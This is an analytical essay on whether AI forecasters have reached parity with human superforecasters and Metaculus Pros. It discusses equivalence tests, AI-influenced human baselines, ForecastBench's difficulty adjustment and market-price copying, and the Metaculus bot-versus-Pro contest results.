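People who consult different chatbots may still share errors, because leading models make similar forecasts. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and two colleagues at Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasters, compared five models on 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus bot tournament. They gave each model the same research system and looked for the best way to divide five forecasts among the models. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 made similar predictions, while Grok 4 and a model that Mantic had trained for forecasting differed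 more from the rest.

The best team had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. On a scale where always guessing 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, excluding Grok lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points, although Grok was only third best on its own. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, since each could largely replace the other. Aitchison and colleagues didn't calculate confidence intervals, and they treat the ranking as more reliable than the exact figures.

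*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found something similar for football. Averaging seven models' forecasts of 104 matches improved on the average model's Brier score by only 0.0047, because the models disagreed little. Neither study included people, so neither measures how much AI advice raises the correlation among human forecasters. But they suggest that a crowd using several popular chatbots may be little more diverse than a crowd using one.

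### What a parity claim has to establish

Many claims that AI has reached human level rest on a significance test that found no difference. The technical report *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes its system as "indistinguishable from superforecasters". The Forecasting Research Institute uses similar words for several models on ForecastBench, and explains in a footnote that it couldn't reject equal accuracy for the top system (p = 0.41). Such a result can mean that the forecasters are about equally good, or that the data are too few or too variable to tell them apart. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner point out in *Beyond "non-significant" results* that treating such a result as proof of no difference is one of the most widespread mistakes in the scientific literature.

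An equivalence test is designed to support a claim that two things are nearly equal. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the usual procedure. Researchers choose a margin in advance, ideally the smallest difference that would matter in practice. They then run two one-sided tests, one to see if they can rule out that the AI is worse by the margin or more, and one to see if they can rule out that it is better by the margin or more. If they can rule out both at the 5% level, they can call the forecasters equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

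No test can show that a difference is exactly zero. A difference can be statistically significant and still count as equivalent if it is clearly above zero and clearly below the margin. If it is neither significant nor equivalent, the study is inconclusive.

The choice of margin largely determines how many questions a study needs. In *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, the margin of 0.081 that Schoenegger and colleagues chose was the conventional "medium" effect of half a standard deviation. With that margin, Lakens calculates that a study needs about 70 observations in each group for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence between two truly equal groups. Schoenegger and colleagues had 31 questions. A margin of a tenth of a standard deviation requires 1,713 per group. At the spread of scores in their study, that margin would be about 0.016 Brier points, which happens to be the Forecasting Research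 Institute's estimate of how much language models improve in a year. (These figures are for two separate groups. Comparing two forecasters question by question usually takes fewer questions, because both face the same hard ones.)

An AI-influenced baseline affects significance and equivalence tests differently. The mixing formula also holds for each question, with (a − h)² in place of D. Both the average difference and its spread across questions therefore shrink by a factor of roughly (1 − w).

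Suppose the AI is really 0.020 worse than unaided people, and the differences across 400 questions have a standard deviation of 0.08. The standard error of the average difference is 0.08/√400 = 0.004, so the real deficit is five standard errors from zero. With w = 0.5, the measured deficit falls to 0.015, but the standard error falls to about 0.002. The measured deficit is therefore about 7.5 standard errors from zero, and a significance test would detect it at least as easily as before.

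The equivalence test is more vulnerable to an AI-influenced baseline. With a margin of 0.02, the AI fails against unaided people, because the 90% confidence interval runs from 0.013 to 0.027. Against the AI-influenced baseline, the interval runs from about 0.012 to 0.018, so the AI passes even though its real deficit is as large as the margin. More data would make the AI more certain to pass. At this weight, any measured gap of up to 0.02 in either direction is compatible with a real gap ranging from 0.05 in the AI's favour to 0.03 against it.

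The mixed baseline makes a real lead easier to miss. Over 100 questions with the same spread, a lead of 0.020 over unaided people is 2.5 standard errors from zero, which is significant. Against the mixed baseline, the lead shrinks to 0.005, or about 1.25 standard errors, which isn't. Over 400 questions, an AI exactly as accurate as unaided people would probably score significantly worse than the mixed baseline, because its apparent deficit of 0.005 is about 2.5 standard errors.

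### Measuring progress over time

Suppose unaided people always score 0.08, an AI improves by 0.016 a year, and D stays at 0.02. The table compares the AI's real progress with its progress as measured against two AI-influenced baselines, for which researchers collect new forecasts every year. The AI weight is always 0.5 in the first baseline and rises from 0 by 0.2 a year in the second.

| Year | Real gap | Measured gap, w always 0.5 | Measured gap, w rising from 0 to 0.6 |
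|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032 worse | 0.021 worse | 0.032 worse |
| 1 | 0.016 worse | 0.013 worse | 0.016 worse |
| 2 | equal | 0.005 worse | 0.005 worse |
| 3 | 0.016 better | 0.003 better | 0.002 better |

With a constant weight of 0.5, the AI appears to improve at half its real speed, and it overtakes the baseline about seven months late. With a rising weight, its progress looks normal at first and then appears to level off near the human score. Someone looking only at the last column could wrongly conclude that AI had reached a limit near human ability, when the apparent plateau came from people starting to use AI.

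A frozen baseline avoids this problem. If researchers compare each new model with the same old human forecasts, they see the AI's full progress. This holds even if AI influenced those forecasts, since that would change the initial gap between AI and humans but not how fast AI improves relative to the baseline. However, new models have to answer new questions, so someone has to estimate how the old forecasters would have done on them. The Forecasting Research Institute says its extrapolation from the 2024 superforecasts grows less reliable over time.

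The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. If they score better than in 2024, AI may be part of the reason, since de Neufville says top forecasters already use it for research. The gap between AI and superforecasters could then widen even if no model got worse.

Forecasts of when AI will overtake people also depend on the baseline. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute extended a straight line towards a fixed human score and projected that language models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass its community by April 2026 and its Pro forecasters by mid-2027. If people improve by using AI, AI will overtake them later than it would overtake unaided people.

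Metaculus has collected new Pro forecasts for each of its bot contests. According to Wilson, the bot team's scores against the Pros, where zero is a tie, were −11.3 and −8.9 in the last two quarters of 2024, −17.7 and −20.0 in the first two of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The last change is far too small to be significant (p = 0.784). The table's last column would produce scores that flatten near zero, but so would chance, or bots that really have drawn level with the Pros. We can't tell which explanation is right from the scores alone, without knowing how much weight the Pros gave to AI.

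### Where the simple formula fails

The formula assumes that people give AI the same weight on every question, which is unlikely. Suppose that unaided people score 0.10 on all questions, while the AI scores 0.05 on half of them and 0.15 on the other half, making them equally accurate overall. If people copy the AI on the questions it is good at and ignore it on the rest, the baseline scores 0.075 and the AI looks 0.025 worse than people. If they copy it only where it is bad, perhaps because it sounds confident about subjects they don't know, the baseline scores 0.125 and the AI looks 0.025 better, a false lead that would be impossible with a constant weight.

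People also differ in how much weight they give the AI. If the weakest forecasters rely on it the most, the human part of the baseline comes mainly from the better forecasters. The baseline then improves more than the formula predicts, and the AI looks worse.

Unlike an average, a median can stay the same when many forecasters copy a chatbot, then change suddenly when a few more do. Suppose five people would forecast 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, and a chatbot says 90%. If the two highest forecasters copy the chatbot, the median stays at 40%, although the average rises from 40% to 54%. If the two lowest copy it instead, the median rises to 60%. Once any three of the five copy it, the median is 90%.

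The advice may also come from a model other than the one being tested. The advising model's accuracy then determines whether the baseline improves. Suppose unaided people and the tested AI both score 0.10, and the people give half the weight to an older chatbot that scores 0.12, again with D = 0.02. The baseline is 0.11 − 0.005 = 0.105, so the tested AI appears slightly better than people when it only equals unaided people. If the chatbot had scored 0.08, the baseline would be 0.085 and the tested AI would look 0.015 worse than people. The ranking of AIs tested on the same questions doesn't change, because they are all compared with the same baseline.

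The exact formula also applies only to the Brier score and to weighted averages. Metaculus uses logarithmic scores, and Aitchison and colleagues note that later work has generalised the decomposition to them. Disagreement still helps an average under those scores, but by different amounts.

You could work backwards from the formula to estimate the unaided baseline if you knew w and how the AI's forecasts differed from people's, but the published comparisons don't report w. The table below gives the direction of the bias when the aim is to compare AI with unaided people. Unless noted otherwise, people adopt a constant share of the tested AI's number and w is between 0 and 1.

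| Condition | Effect on the human baseline | How the AI looks |
|---|---|---|
| AI is worse than people by more than (1 − w)D | Gets worse | Better than it is, though still behind |
| AI is worse by less than (1 − w)D, or equal | Improves | Worse than it is |
| AI is better by less than wD | Improves | Behind, although really ahead |
| AI is better by more than wD | Improves | Ahead, but by less than it really is |
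| People copy the AI outright (w = 1) | Becomes the AI's own forecast | Equal, whatever the real gap |
| AI supplies only correct and useful facts | Usually improves | Worse than it is |
| People adopt numbers from a much weaker model | Usually gets worse | Better than it is, possibly ahead when it isn't |
| People rely on AI mainly where it is wrong | Gets worse | Better than it is, possibly ahead when it isn't |
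| A minority copies the AI and the baseline is a median | Anything from no change to a large shift | Depends on who copies |
| Researchers renew the baseline while people gain from better AI | Improves over time | Slower to progress than it is |
| Researchers keep the baseline frozen | Stays the same | Its progress shows in full, if the adjustment for new questions is sound |

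## What does parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench compare?

The parity claim on ForecastBench compares forecasts by AI systems of 2026 with those that 39 superforecasters made on different questions over nine days in July 2024. Chatbots available at the time could have influenced the superforecasters' forecasts, but AI systems released since then could not. The superforecasters also saw a market price for nearly half of their questions, as many of the AI systems do, and the price makes a large difference to the models' scores.

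### The questions and the people

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training. New questions are released every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes by filling templates from regularly updated data on conflicts, economic statistics, share prices, the weather and Wikipedia pages. One example is whether a French weather station will record a higher temperature on a later date than on the day forecasts are due. The other half are market questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, which come from Metaculus, the RAND Forecasting Initiative and the prediction markets Manifold and Polymarket.

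In July 2024 the researchers asked two groups 200 questions. One group was 500 members of the public, recruited through Prolific and Facebook advertisements and paid $10 each to answer 20 random questions in about an hour. Each question received about 49 answers.

The 39 superforecasters had nine days to make their forecasts and were guaranteed $1,000, plus bonuses for accuracy. Each started with 20 random questions and worked alone for roughly the first half of that time. After that, they could read one another's forecasts and reasoning, discuss the questions, revise their answers and take on more questions. On average, about eight superforecasters answered each question, but some questions had only three. The human baseline for both groups is the median forecast on each question.

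| Brier score in the 2024 round (lower is better) | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the market price | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without the price | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
| Market price on the due date, and 50% on dataset questions | 0.250 | 0.073 | 0.162 |

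The superforecasters were more accurate than the public and the best model (p < 0.001 for both). Claude was more accurate than the public on dataset questions but less accurate on market questions.

The last row of the table is a dummy forecaster that ForecastBench uses to fill in missing answers. On market questions, it did as well as the superforecasters by submitting the market price. But some of those questions hadn't resolved, and the researchers scored them against the latest market price, which favours anyone who submits a price. By August 2026, 57 of the market questions had resolved. Dominus calculates that the superforecasters did better than the market price on those, scoring 0.083 compared with 0.100.

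The overall score weights the dataset and market scores equally, so the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions count as much as their 521 resolved dataset forecasts. Each market question therefore has about nine times the weight of a dataset forecast.

### Could the 2024 forecasters use AI?

Karger and colleagues describe how they recruited, paid and instructed both groups, but mention no rule about language models. They excluded some members of the public for answering very quickly or sharing an IP address with many other respondents. Those checks catch careless people and automated submissions, but not someone who consults a chatbot while answering.

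The one sign that the researchers looked for AI use is a field called "suspected_LLM", which they mention leaving out of the superforecasters' published data. The tables that define the fields don't include it. The researchers probably flagged suspicious answers from the public but did not check the superforecasters' answers in the same way. In their account of the surveys, they don't report how many answers they flagged, and it is unclear whether they removed any.

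The superforecasters reported their search terms and the web addresses they found useful. A chatbot's address in those lists would show that somebody consulted one, but its absence would prove little, because people chose what to report. Someone could also search their written reasoning for mentions of AI.

AI may have influenced the 2024 baseline, but probably not much. Suppose the superforecasters gave 10% of the weight to the best model of the day, which scored 0.122, and typically disagreed with it by 14 percentage points. The mixing formula then implies that their overall score of 0.096 would have been about 0.095 without the model's influence. At a weight of 30%, it would have been about 0.091. These weights are guesses, and the formula describes averages rather than medians. In both cases, the baseline would be slightly too easy for today's AI to beat. If the superforecasters used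 chatbots only to find facts, the baseline would more likely be slightly too hard to beat.

The public baseline is harder to judge. A typical respondent who copied Claude would have been about as accurate as the whole group's median forecast, which is probably better than they could do alone. Xu and Malkin found a low rate of suspected AI use on Prolific a year later, but that may not apply to ForecastBench, which also recruited through Facebook and used a different task.

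### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

The superforecasters haven't forecast for ForecastBench since 2024. Neither GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, nor the systems in the parity claim forecast any of the same questions as them. A plain average of Brier scores would favor whoever got the easier questions, so in October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute switched to a "difficulty-adjusted" score. The adjustment works differently for the two kinds of question.

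On dataset questions, the institute uses a statistical model (two-way fixed effects) that estimates the difficulty of every question and the skill of every forecaster together. For example, if the superforecasters beat an old AI model by 0.03 in 2024, and a new system beats the same old model by 0.04 on questions from 2026, then the new system is 0.01 ahead of the superforecasters. This assumes the old model is equally good in both years, which is doubtful because its training data gets more out of date. According to Dominus, ForecastBench stops using an AI model to estimate difficulty once the model is more than a year past its training cutoff. The comparison between 2024 and 2026 therefore has to go through several AI models in turn, and each step adds some error.

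On market questions, the market price connects the two years. The adjusted score for one question is

(forecast − outcome)² − (market price on the due date − outcome)²

If the market gives 40% to something that happens and a forecaster gives 60%, the adjusted score is 0.16 − 0.36 = −0.20. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market. The superforecasters averaged −0.0173, and a system from Cassi AI averaged −0.0220.

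To turn this into the published Brier Index, ForecastBench adds back the market's average squared error, C, and takes

100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C))

In August 2026, C was 0.0769. That gives the superforecasters √0.0596 = 0.244, or an index of 75.6, and Cassi 76.6.

C changes as more questions resolve. In April 2026 it was about 0.056, and the superforecasters' index on market questions was 80.3. That index fell almost five points in four months, although the superforecasters made no new forecasts, because the market did worse on the questions that had resolved since. This doesn't affect rankings on any one date, but comparing index values from different dates is misleading.

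This drift does not explain the AI systems' progress. In April, the closest AI system scored 75.8 on market questions, according to Good Judgment. Inverting the formula gives an adjusted score of about +0.002, slightly worse than the market price. Cassi's August score of −0.022 is better by 0.024, which is more than the institute had estimated language models improve in a year.

### The claim of July 2026

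*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) reported that in January 2026 the best AI systems were still 0.017 Brier points behind superforecasters, and that the trend pointed to parity in November. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. It tested the hypothesis that each system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

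If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction, 41% of the time. The corresponding figure for the xAI and DeepMind systems is about 15%. These results are not good evidence of a difference, but the institute's announcement included no equivalence test that could support a claim of equality.

The institute also reported that Cassi's system and an anonymous entry had overtaken the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before. It thinks market questions are in some ways the better test, because they often require judgement about one-off events, while dataset questions reward looking up numbers and calculating base rates. On dataset questions, AI had caught up in May, and by July 17 entries were ahead on a preliminary leaderboard.

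Cassi's lead on market questions is 0.0047 Brier points, or one point on the index, which is small compared with its uncertainty. Dominus gives 95% intervals for the adjusted scores of −0.040 to −0.006 for Cassi and −0.035 to −0.002 for the superforecasters. If the two estimates are independent, a reasonable assumption when they share no questions, the standard error of the difference is about 0.012, more than twice the lead.

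The institute attached similar cautions to its own claim. It noted that the extrapolation from 2024 is getting weaker, that the confidence intervals overlap substantially, and that the rankings may change as more questions resolve. It considers the results "more consistent with superforecaster parity than with outperformance". That seems right if "parity" means only that the results are consistent with equal performance.

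An earlier objection to ForecastBench was that it compared one model's forecast with the median of a group. This objection applies less to these entries, because Cassi's system combines forecasts from several models and xAI's January entry averaged eight forecasts from one model.

### Good Judgment's reply

Good Judgment replied a week later that the contest had ended two years earlier, because the human forecasts were collected only in 2024. The company sells superforecasting, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but readers can check its objections against the researchers' methods.

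The snapshot's age is also an advantage, which the company doesn't mention. July 2024 is a better baseline date than July 2026 for judging whether AI has caught up with people who had little help from it. But nobody knows how the same people would have done on the 2026 questions, so the comparison relies on the adjustment to estimate that.

Good Judgment also complained that the superforecasters had worked "largely alone, with minimal updating", and in April it wrote that they had not worked in teams. The April claim is hard to reconcile with Karger and colleagues' account, in which the superforecasters could discuss every question and revise their answers from about halfway through. But a few days of optional discussion among people assigned to different questions differs from working in an established team. Good Judgment says its smallest client projects normally involve at least 16 superforecasters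 per question, twice ForecastBench's average, who keep updating as news arrives.

ForecastBench compares people and AI systems at making a single forecast per question on a given date. Neither can revise the forecast afterwards, so the lack of updates doesn't make the comparison unfair. But it does leave out the work of following a question for months, which is much of what Good Judgment sells.

A stronger objection is that the superforecasters answered the dataset questions in 2024 without having seen the format before, whereas developers now know the templates and data sources and can build tools for them in advance. This could make AI look better than it would on unfamiliar questions, though knowing the template doesn't reveal the answer.

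Good Judgment also disputes that market questions are much different. It points out that the institute's own examples include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports databases and climate records settle those questions, and presumably help in forecasting them too.

Some superforecasters had raised similar doubts before AI caught up. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028. Good Judgment quotes a superforecaster who warned that if enough systems are tested every two weeks, "eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". That is a fair concern about any single entry at the top of a leaderboard, but chance is a weaker explanation of why systems from three separate companies all came close.

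### The price that everyone saw

ForecastBench attaches a recent value to each question. For a dataset question, this is the latest figure in the series, such as yesterday's temperature. For a market question, it is the price or crowd forecast from about ten days before the forecasts are due (the "shown price").

The human forecasters saw the market price, as the models did. An earlier version of the benchmark paper, *ForecastBench* (2024), reproduces a screen from the public survey. The question was whether the average global temperature in 2024 would exceed that of 2023, and below it were a "last recorded value" of 75.66% and a link to the Manifold market. Anyone who followed the link could have seen the current price too. Some superforecasters discussed the price in their reasoning. Dominus quotes one who wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

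AI could also have influenced people's forecasts indirectly. If bots had moved a price in July 2024, people who relied on that price would have absorbed some of the bots' judgement, even if they never used a chatbot. ForecastBench didn't measure whether bots had moved any of these prices.

Everyone had the market price, so a market score means little until we know what copying that price would score. Dominus, who analysed 423,396 resolved market forecasts, calls that score the copier line. Under ForecastBench's own scoring rule, submitting the price from the due date would give an adjusted score of exactly zero and an index of 72.26. The price forecasters were shown is older and its squared error is about 0.0076 higher, so submitting it unchanged gives an index of 100 × (1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) = 70.93.

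| August 2026, market questions | Brier Index (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the shown price | 70.93 |
| Copying the price from the due date | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

ForecastBench runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the price in the prompt and once without. Without the price, they are barely better than answering 50% every time. Adding it improves their scores by more than 16 points, but they still do worse than the price itself, so on average they lose accuracy by departing from it. These are language models with basic prompts and no search or other tools. The result is weak evidence of how Cassi's system would do without the price, because nobody has published that comparison.

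The superforecasters scored 4.67 points higher than copying the shown price would, and Cassi scored 5.67 points higher. Both appear to have added something beyond that price. This margin is a better result than a high score alone, because copying the price can't produce it.

### Has anyone beaten the market?

Dominus tested each of 527 forecasters against the market and, after correcting for the number of tests, found that 442 did significantly worse and none did significantly better. The correction is needed because, among enough forecasters, a few will come out ahead by chance. About 90 of the 527 could plausibly be level with the market. If all of them were, about two would look significantly better by chance before the correction. Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) are the only two that do.

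Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi should be judged without the correction because other people had named them before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, whom the researchers chose as the benchmark's human standard in 2024, before anyone knew how they would score. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the institute singled out its system for having ranked so high. Picking the best of hundreds of entries and then testing it on much the same data makes its p-value misleadingly small. Testing it on new questions would show whether its lead is real.

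Dominus also describes the 442 failures as forecasters who did worse than the price they were shown, but the adjusted score compares them with the price on the due date, which is about ten days newer. A forecaster can do worse than the newer price and still improve on the older one. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 239 did no better than the due-date price, but only 204 did no better than copying the shown price would have done. The remaining quarter or so beat copying, although many of those leads may also be due to chance.

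The essay is a forum post by a pseudonymous writer and has had no formal review. But the scoring code and the data are public, and the value of C that Dominus calculated from the questions closely matches the one implied by the leaderboard.

### Does a forecast close to the price show copying?

In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. The institute was trying to explain why GPT-4.5 led on market questions although newer models had joined the benchmark, and it concluded that several models, including GPT-4.5, simply copied the price. Good Judgment later repeated the figure when it criticized the parity claim, but GPT-4.5 is not one of the systems in that claim.

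A high correlation is weak evidence by itself, since good forecasters who follow the same news tend to agree anyway. They should agree even more on ForecastBench, because half of its market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and anyone who can recognise a near-certainty will forecast close to that price.

GPT-4.5 submitted the exact price ForecastBench had shown it on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts differed from the price by a median of half a percentage point. A model forecasting independently would be unlikely to match the price so often, so GPT-4.5 probably copied the price on those 26 questions.

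There is less evidence about outside entries. In one anonymous entry, 67% of forecasts are within half a percentage point of a market price, and in another, 58% are. These systems may have used the price they were shown, looked up a newer one or arrived at similar numbers independently. Their developers don't publish their prompts, and Dominus claims only that the forecasts resemble the prices.

Cassi says its system first makes its own forecast, and if that differs a lot from the market price, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. Bastani and colleagues reported that this step improved the system's score by nearly 0.01 Brier points. The institute said in July that the overall design was similar, so the version that passed the superforecasters probably still does something like this. Consulting the price is fair because the superforecasters had it too, but it means Cassi's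 result is evidence about AI with access to the forecast of a human crowd (or a crowd of humans and bots), not about AI forecasting on its own.

### What if AI has made the prices better?

On market questions, ForecastBench scores the superforecasters relative to the market's errors in 2024, and newer AI systems relative to the market's errors in 2025 and 2026. If AI traders have made prices more accurate since 2024, the newer systems are compared with a harder baseline, and the leaderboard understates their margin over the superforecasters. This is an inference, and nobody has measured the effect.

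Suppose AI trading has lowered the market's Brier score by 0.005. An AI system whose forecasts didn't change would then have an adjusted score 0.005 worse than against the old market. Cassi's lead over the superforecasters on market questions is 0.0047, so correcting for a change of that size would roughly double it.

The real bias would probably be smaller, because a system that consults the price also benefits when the price improves. If half of the improvement passes into its forecasts, the leaderboard understates its margin by 0.0025. There is no bias for an entry that copies the price from the due date, since it scores zero however good the market is. If bots have instead made prices worse, the newer systems look better than they should.

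Dataset questions escape the problem, as their scores don't depend on any market. At most half of the overall comparison is exposed.

We can't tell from the market's average error whether prices have become more or less accurate. C rose by 37% between April and August 2026, but that reflects which questions had resolved by then and doesn't mean that traders had become less accurate. A proper test would compare prices from 2024 and 2026 on questions matched for platform, subject, number of traders and time left before resolution. If the later prices were more accurate, researchers would still need trading records that identify automated accounts to see whether bots were responsible or the markets had simply attracted more people.

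A more direct solution is to have superforecasters and AI systems answer the same new questions. Both would then face the same market, and their Brier scores could be compared without adjustment.

### The next round of superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute planned a superforecaster round for the autumn. As of early October 2026, there seems to be no public report that it has taken place, and no published rule on whether participants may use AI.

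The rule will matter more than it would have in 2024, when the best model was 0.026 Brier points behind the superforecasters, so they had little to gain from adopting its forecasts. If the best systems are now about as accurate as superforecasters, a superforecaster who averages their own forecast with an AI's would usually become more accurate. The institute acknowledged in October 2025 that superforecasters might improve by using language models.

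If the institute forbids AI and can enforce the ban, the new round will compare AI with unaided superforecasters on the same questions. If it allows AI and records who used it, the round will compare AI with superforecasters as they now work. If it does neither, nobody will be able to tell which comparison the round made.

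## Do Metaculus contests compare bots with unaided people?

Metaculus contests probably don't compare bots with unaided people. Metaculus keeps its bots and its Pro forecasters from seeing each other's forecasts, but in its accounts of the contests it mentions no rule against Pros using AI and no record of how much they use it. Two Metaculus staff members have suggested that better AI tools may have helped the Pros. The people who entered the Metaculus Cup, an open contest that an AI won in summer 2026, may also have used AI.

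### How a season works

FutureEval is Metaculus's programme for comparing AI forecasters with people, and it grew out of a series of bot contests that began in 2024. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, analysed the season that ran from January to April 2026. Metaculus organised it as follows:

1. Each week it prepared questions for the bots, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and picked about a third of them at random for the Pros as well. After it dropped faulty questions, there were 99 shared questions and 198 that only the bots had answered.
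2. Ten Pros had three days to forecast each shared question. They could see one another's forecasts and discuss the question in the comments.
3. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half before the question closed. Neither side could see the other's forecasts.
4. Metaculus ranked 173 bots by their scores on the bot-only questions and made the top ten its bot team.
5. It combined the forecasts on each side into a team forecast, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and compared the two teams on the 99 shared questions.

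Metaculus chose the bots for its team using separate questions, so the team isn't made up of bots that were merely lucky on the 99 shared ones. The result still depends on which bots are in the team. In summer 2026, Wilson found that the ten best bots were almost level with the Pros, but a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points worse, so a claim that "bots" have caught up with the Pros applies only to the best few.

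The Pros also work together. Each Pro can read nine other experts' forecasts before settling on a number, whereas each bot forecasts alone and Metaculus combines the results afterwards. This probably makes the human baseline a higher standard than ten experts working separately.

### The scores

The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. If the answer is yes, the score is

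100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

If the answer is no, the formula uses the probabilities the two teams gave to "no". Suppose the bots give an event 60% and the Pros give it 75%. If the event happens, the score is 100 × ln(0.60/0.75) = −22. If it doesn't, the score is 100 × ln(0.40/0.25) = +47, because the Pros were more confident that it would. An average of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative average means the Pros did better.

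| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

(The summer interval is a calculation from Wilson's two-sided p-value of 0.935.)

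An average score of −20 means that when the Pros gave 60% to the outcome that occurred, the bots typically gave it about 49%. At an average of −1.25, the bots typically gave it about 59%.

Metaculus also ranks the Pros and bots as individuals. Wilson and Bash of Metaculus found that all ten Pros finished above every bot in the first quarter of 2025. Pros took nine of the top ten places in spring 2026 and six in summer 2026, including the top four. These rankings suggest a clearer human lead than the team scores do, but the Pros, unlike the bots, had seen their colleagues' forecasts, so each Pro's score partly reflects the team's work. Metaculus warns that the more individuals it compares, the more likely it is that at least one is ranked wrongly by chance.

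### Why the last two results don't establish a tie

The spring interval runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots could be anywhere from almost five points behind the Pros to more than two points ahead. Metaculus says that the result "should not be confused with a tie".

The summer result is weaker evidence for equality than the spring result because its interval is wider, even though its score is closer to zero and its p-value is 0.935.

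Suppose an equivalence test counted any gap under five points as too small to matter. Five points is roughly the difference between assigning 60% and 57% to the outcome that occurs. The spring result would pass, with a 90% interval of about −4.3 to 1.8, but the summer result would narrowly fail, with an interval of about −5.6 to 5.0. The five-point margin is only an illustration, and both results would pass with a margin of six.

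The teams' spring forecasts also differed in a way that the close average doesn't show. The Pros scored better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. We'd expect this if the Pros were more confident. Suppose an event really has a 10% chance, the Pros give it 5% and the bots give it 15%. The Pros win nine times out of ten, by 11 points each time, and lose the tenth by 110, so the bots average about one point more per question. Winning most of the questions therefore doesn't show that the Pros were better.

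The gap did shrink between mid-2025 and spring 2026. The intervals for those two seasons don't overlap, and the change of almost 19 points is about four times its standard error.

### What hiding the forecasts prevents

A bot can't copy the Pros because their contest is private. The Pros can't copy the bots' submitted forecasts either.

However, nothing in this arrangement stops a Pro from consulting the bots' underlying models at any point in the three days. When Metaculus surveyed the makers of the spring bots, the ten highest-placed respondents outside its own staff all said they used GPT-5.2 or a later OpenAI model for their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4.

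A determined Pro could get even closer to the hidden forecasts by running a bot's code. Metaculus publishes the code and prompt of its own bots, and the code of nostreambot, one of the ten bots on the spring team, is also public. If it was public during the season, a Pro could have run it then. There is no sign that anyone did this, and a bot's answers vary from run to run, but hiding the submitted forecasts wouldn't have prevented it.

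Bots and Pros can also draw on the same outside forecasts. Mantic, which had the best bot in early 2025 apart from Metaculus's own, told Wilson and Bash that its system used "external forecasts" along with news and economic data. If a prediction market covers the same event, a bot and a Pro can both look up the price.

Metaculus's accounts of the early 2025 and spring 2026 seasons describe how it selects Pros, how long they have and what they can see. The accounts don't mention any rule on whether Pros may use AI, or any attempt to record whether they do. Bot makers have to fill in a survey on their models and methods before they can receive a prize, but neither account mentions a similar survey of Pros.

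Metaculus seems to assume that Pros use AI. Wilson and Bash wrote that the Pros "have access to better AI tools that can speed up their own research process", which suggests that Metaculus hasn't banned these tools. The remark is about research, so we can't tell from it whether any Pro adopts a model's probability. Metaculus has since released its own tool, Autocast. Hanania says in *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* that it can forecast almost any question a user asks. Autocast will make it even easier for people on the site to get an AI forecast before they give their own.

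FutureEval is therefore good evidence about how the best bots compare with Pros as they now work. We can't adjust −0.26 to estimate how the bots would compare with Pros working without AI, because even whether to raise or lower it depends on how the Pros used AI.

### Did the Pros improve with AI too?

Language models became much better at forecasting between 2024 and mid-2025, yet the bots did not visibly gain on the Pros over the first four seasons. If AI was also improving the Pros' forecasts, that would explain why.

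There is separate evidence that the models did improve. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, the economist Janna Lu gave 12 models the same Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024. GPT-4o, available at the time, had a Brier score of 0.188. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 0.135, with a standard error of about 0.01 for each model. Lu supplied only news that was available when each question opened, so the improvement wasn't due to o3 seeing later articles. In the second quarter of 2025, a simple Metaculus bot running o3 came second out of 96 in the bot contest. Metaculus reported that the Pros beat the bot team by 20 points that same quarter, their biggest win so far.

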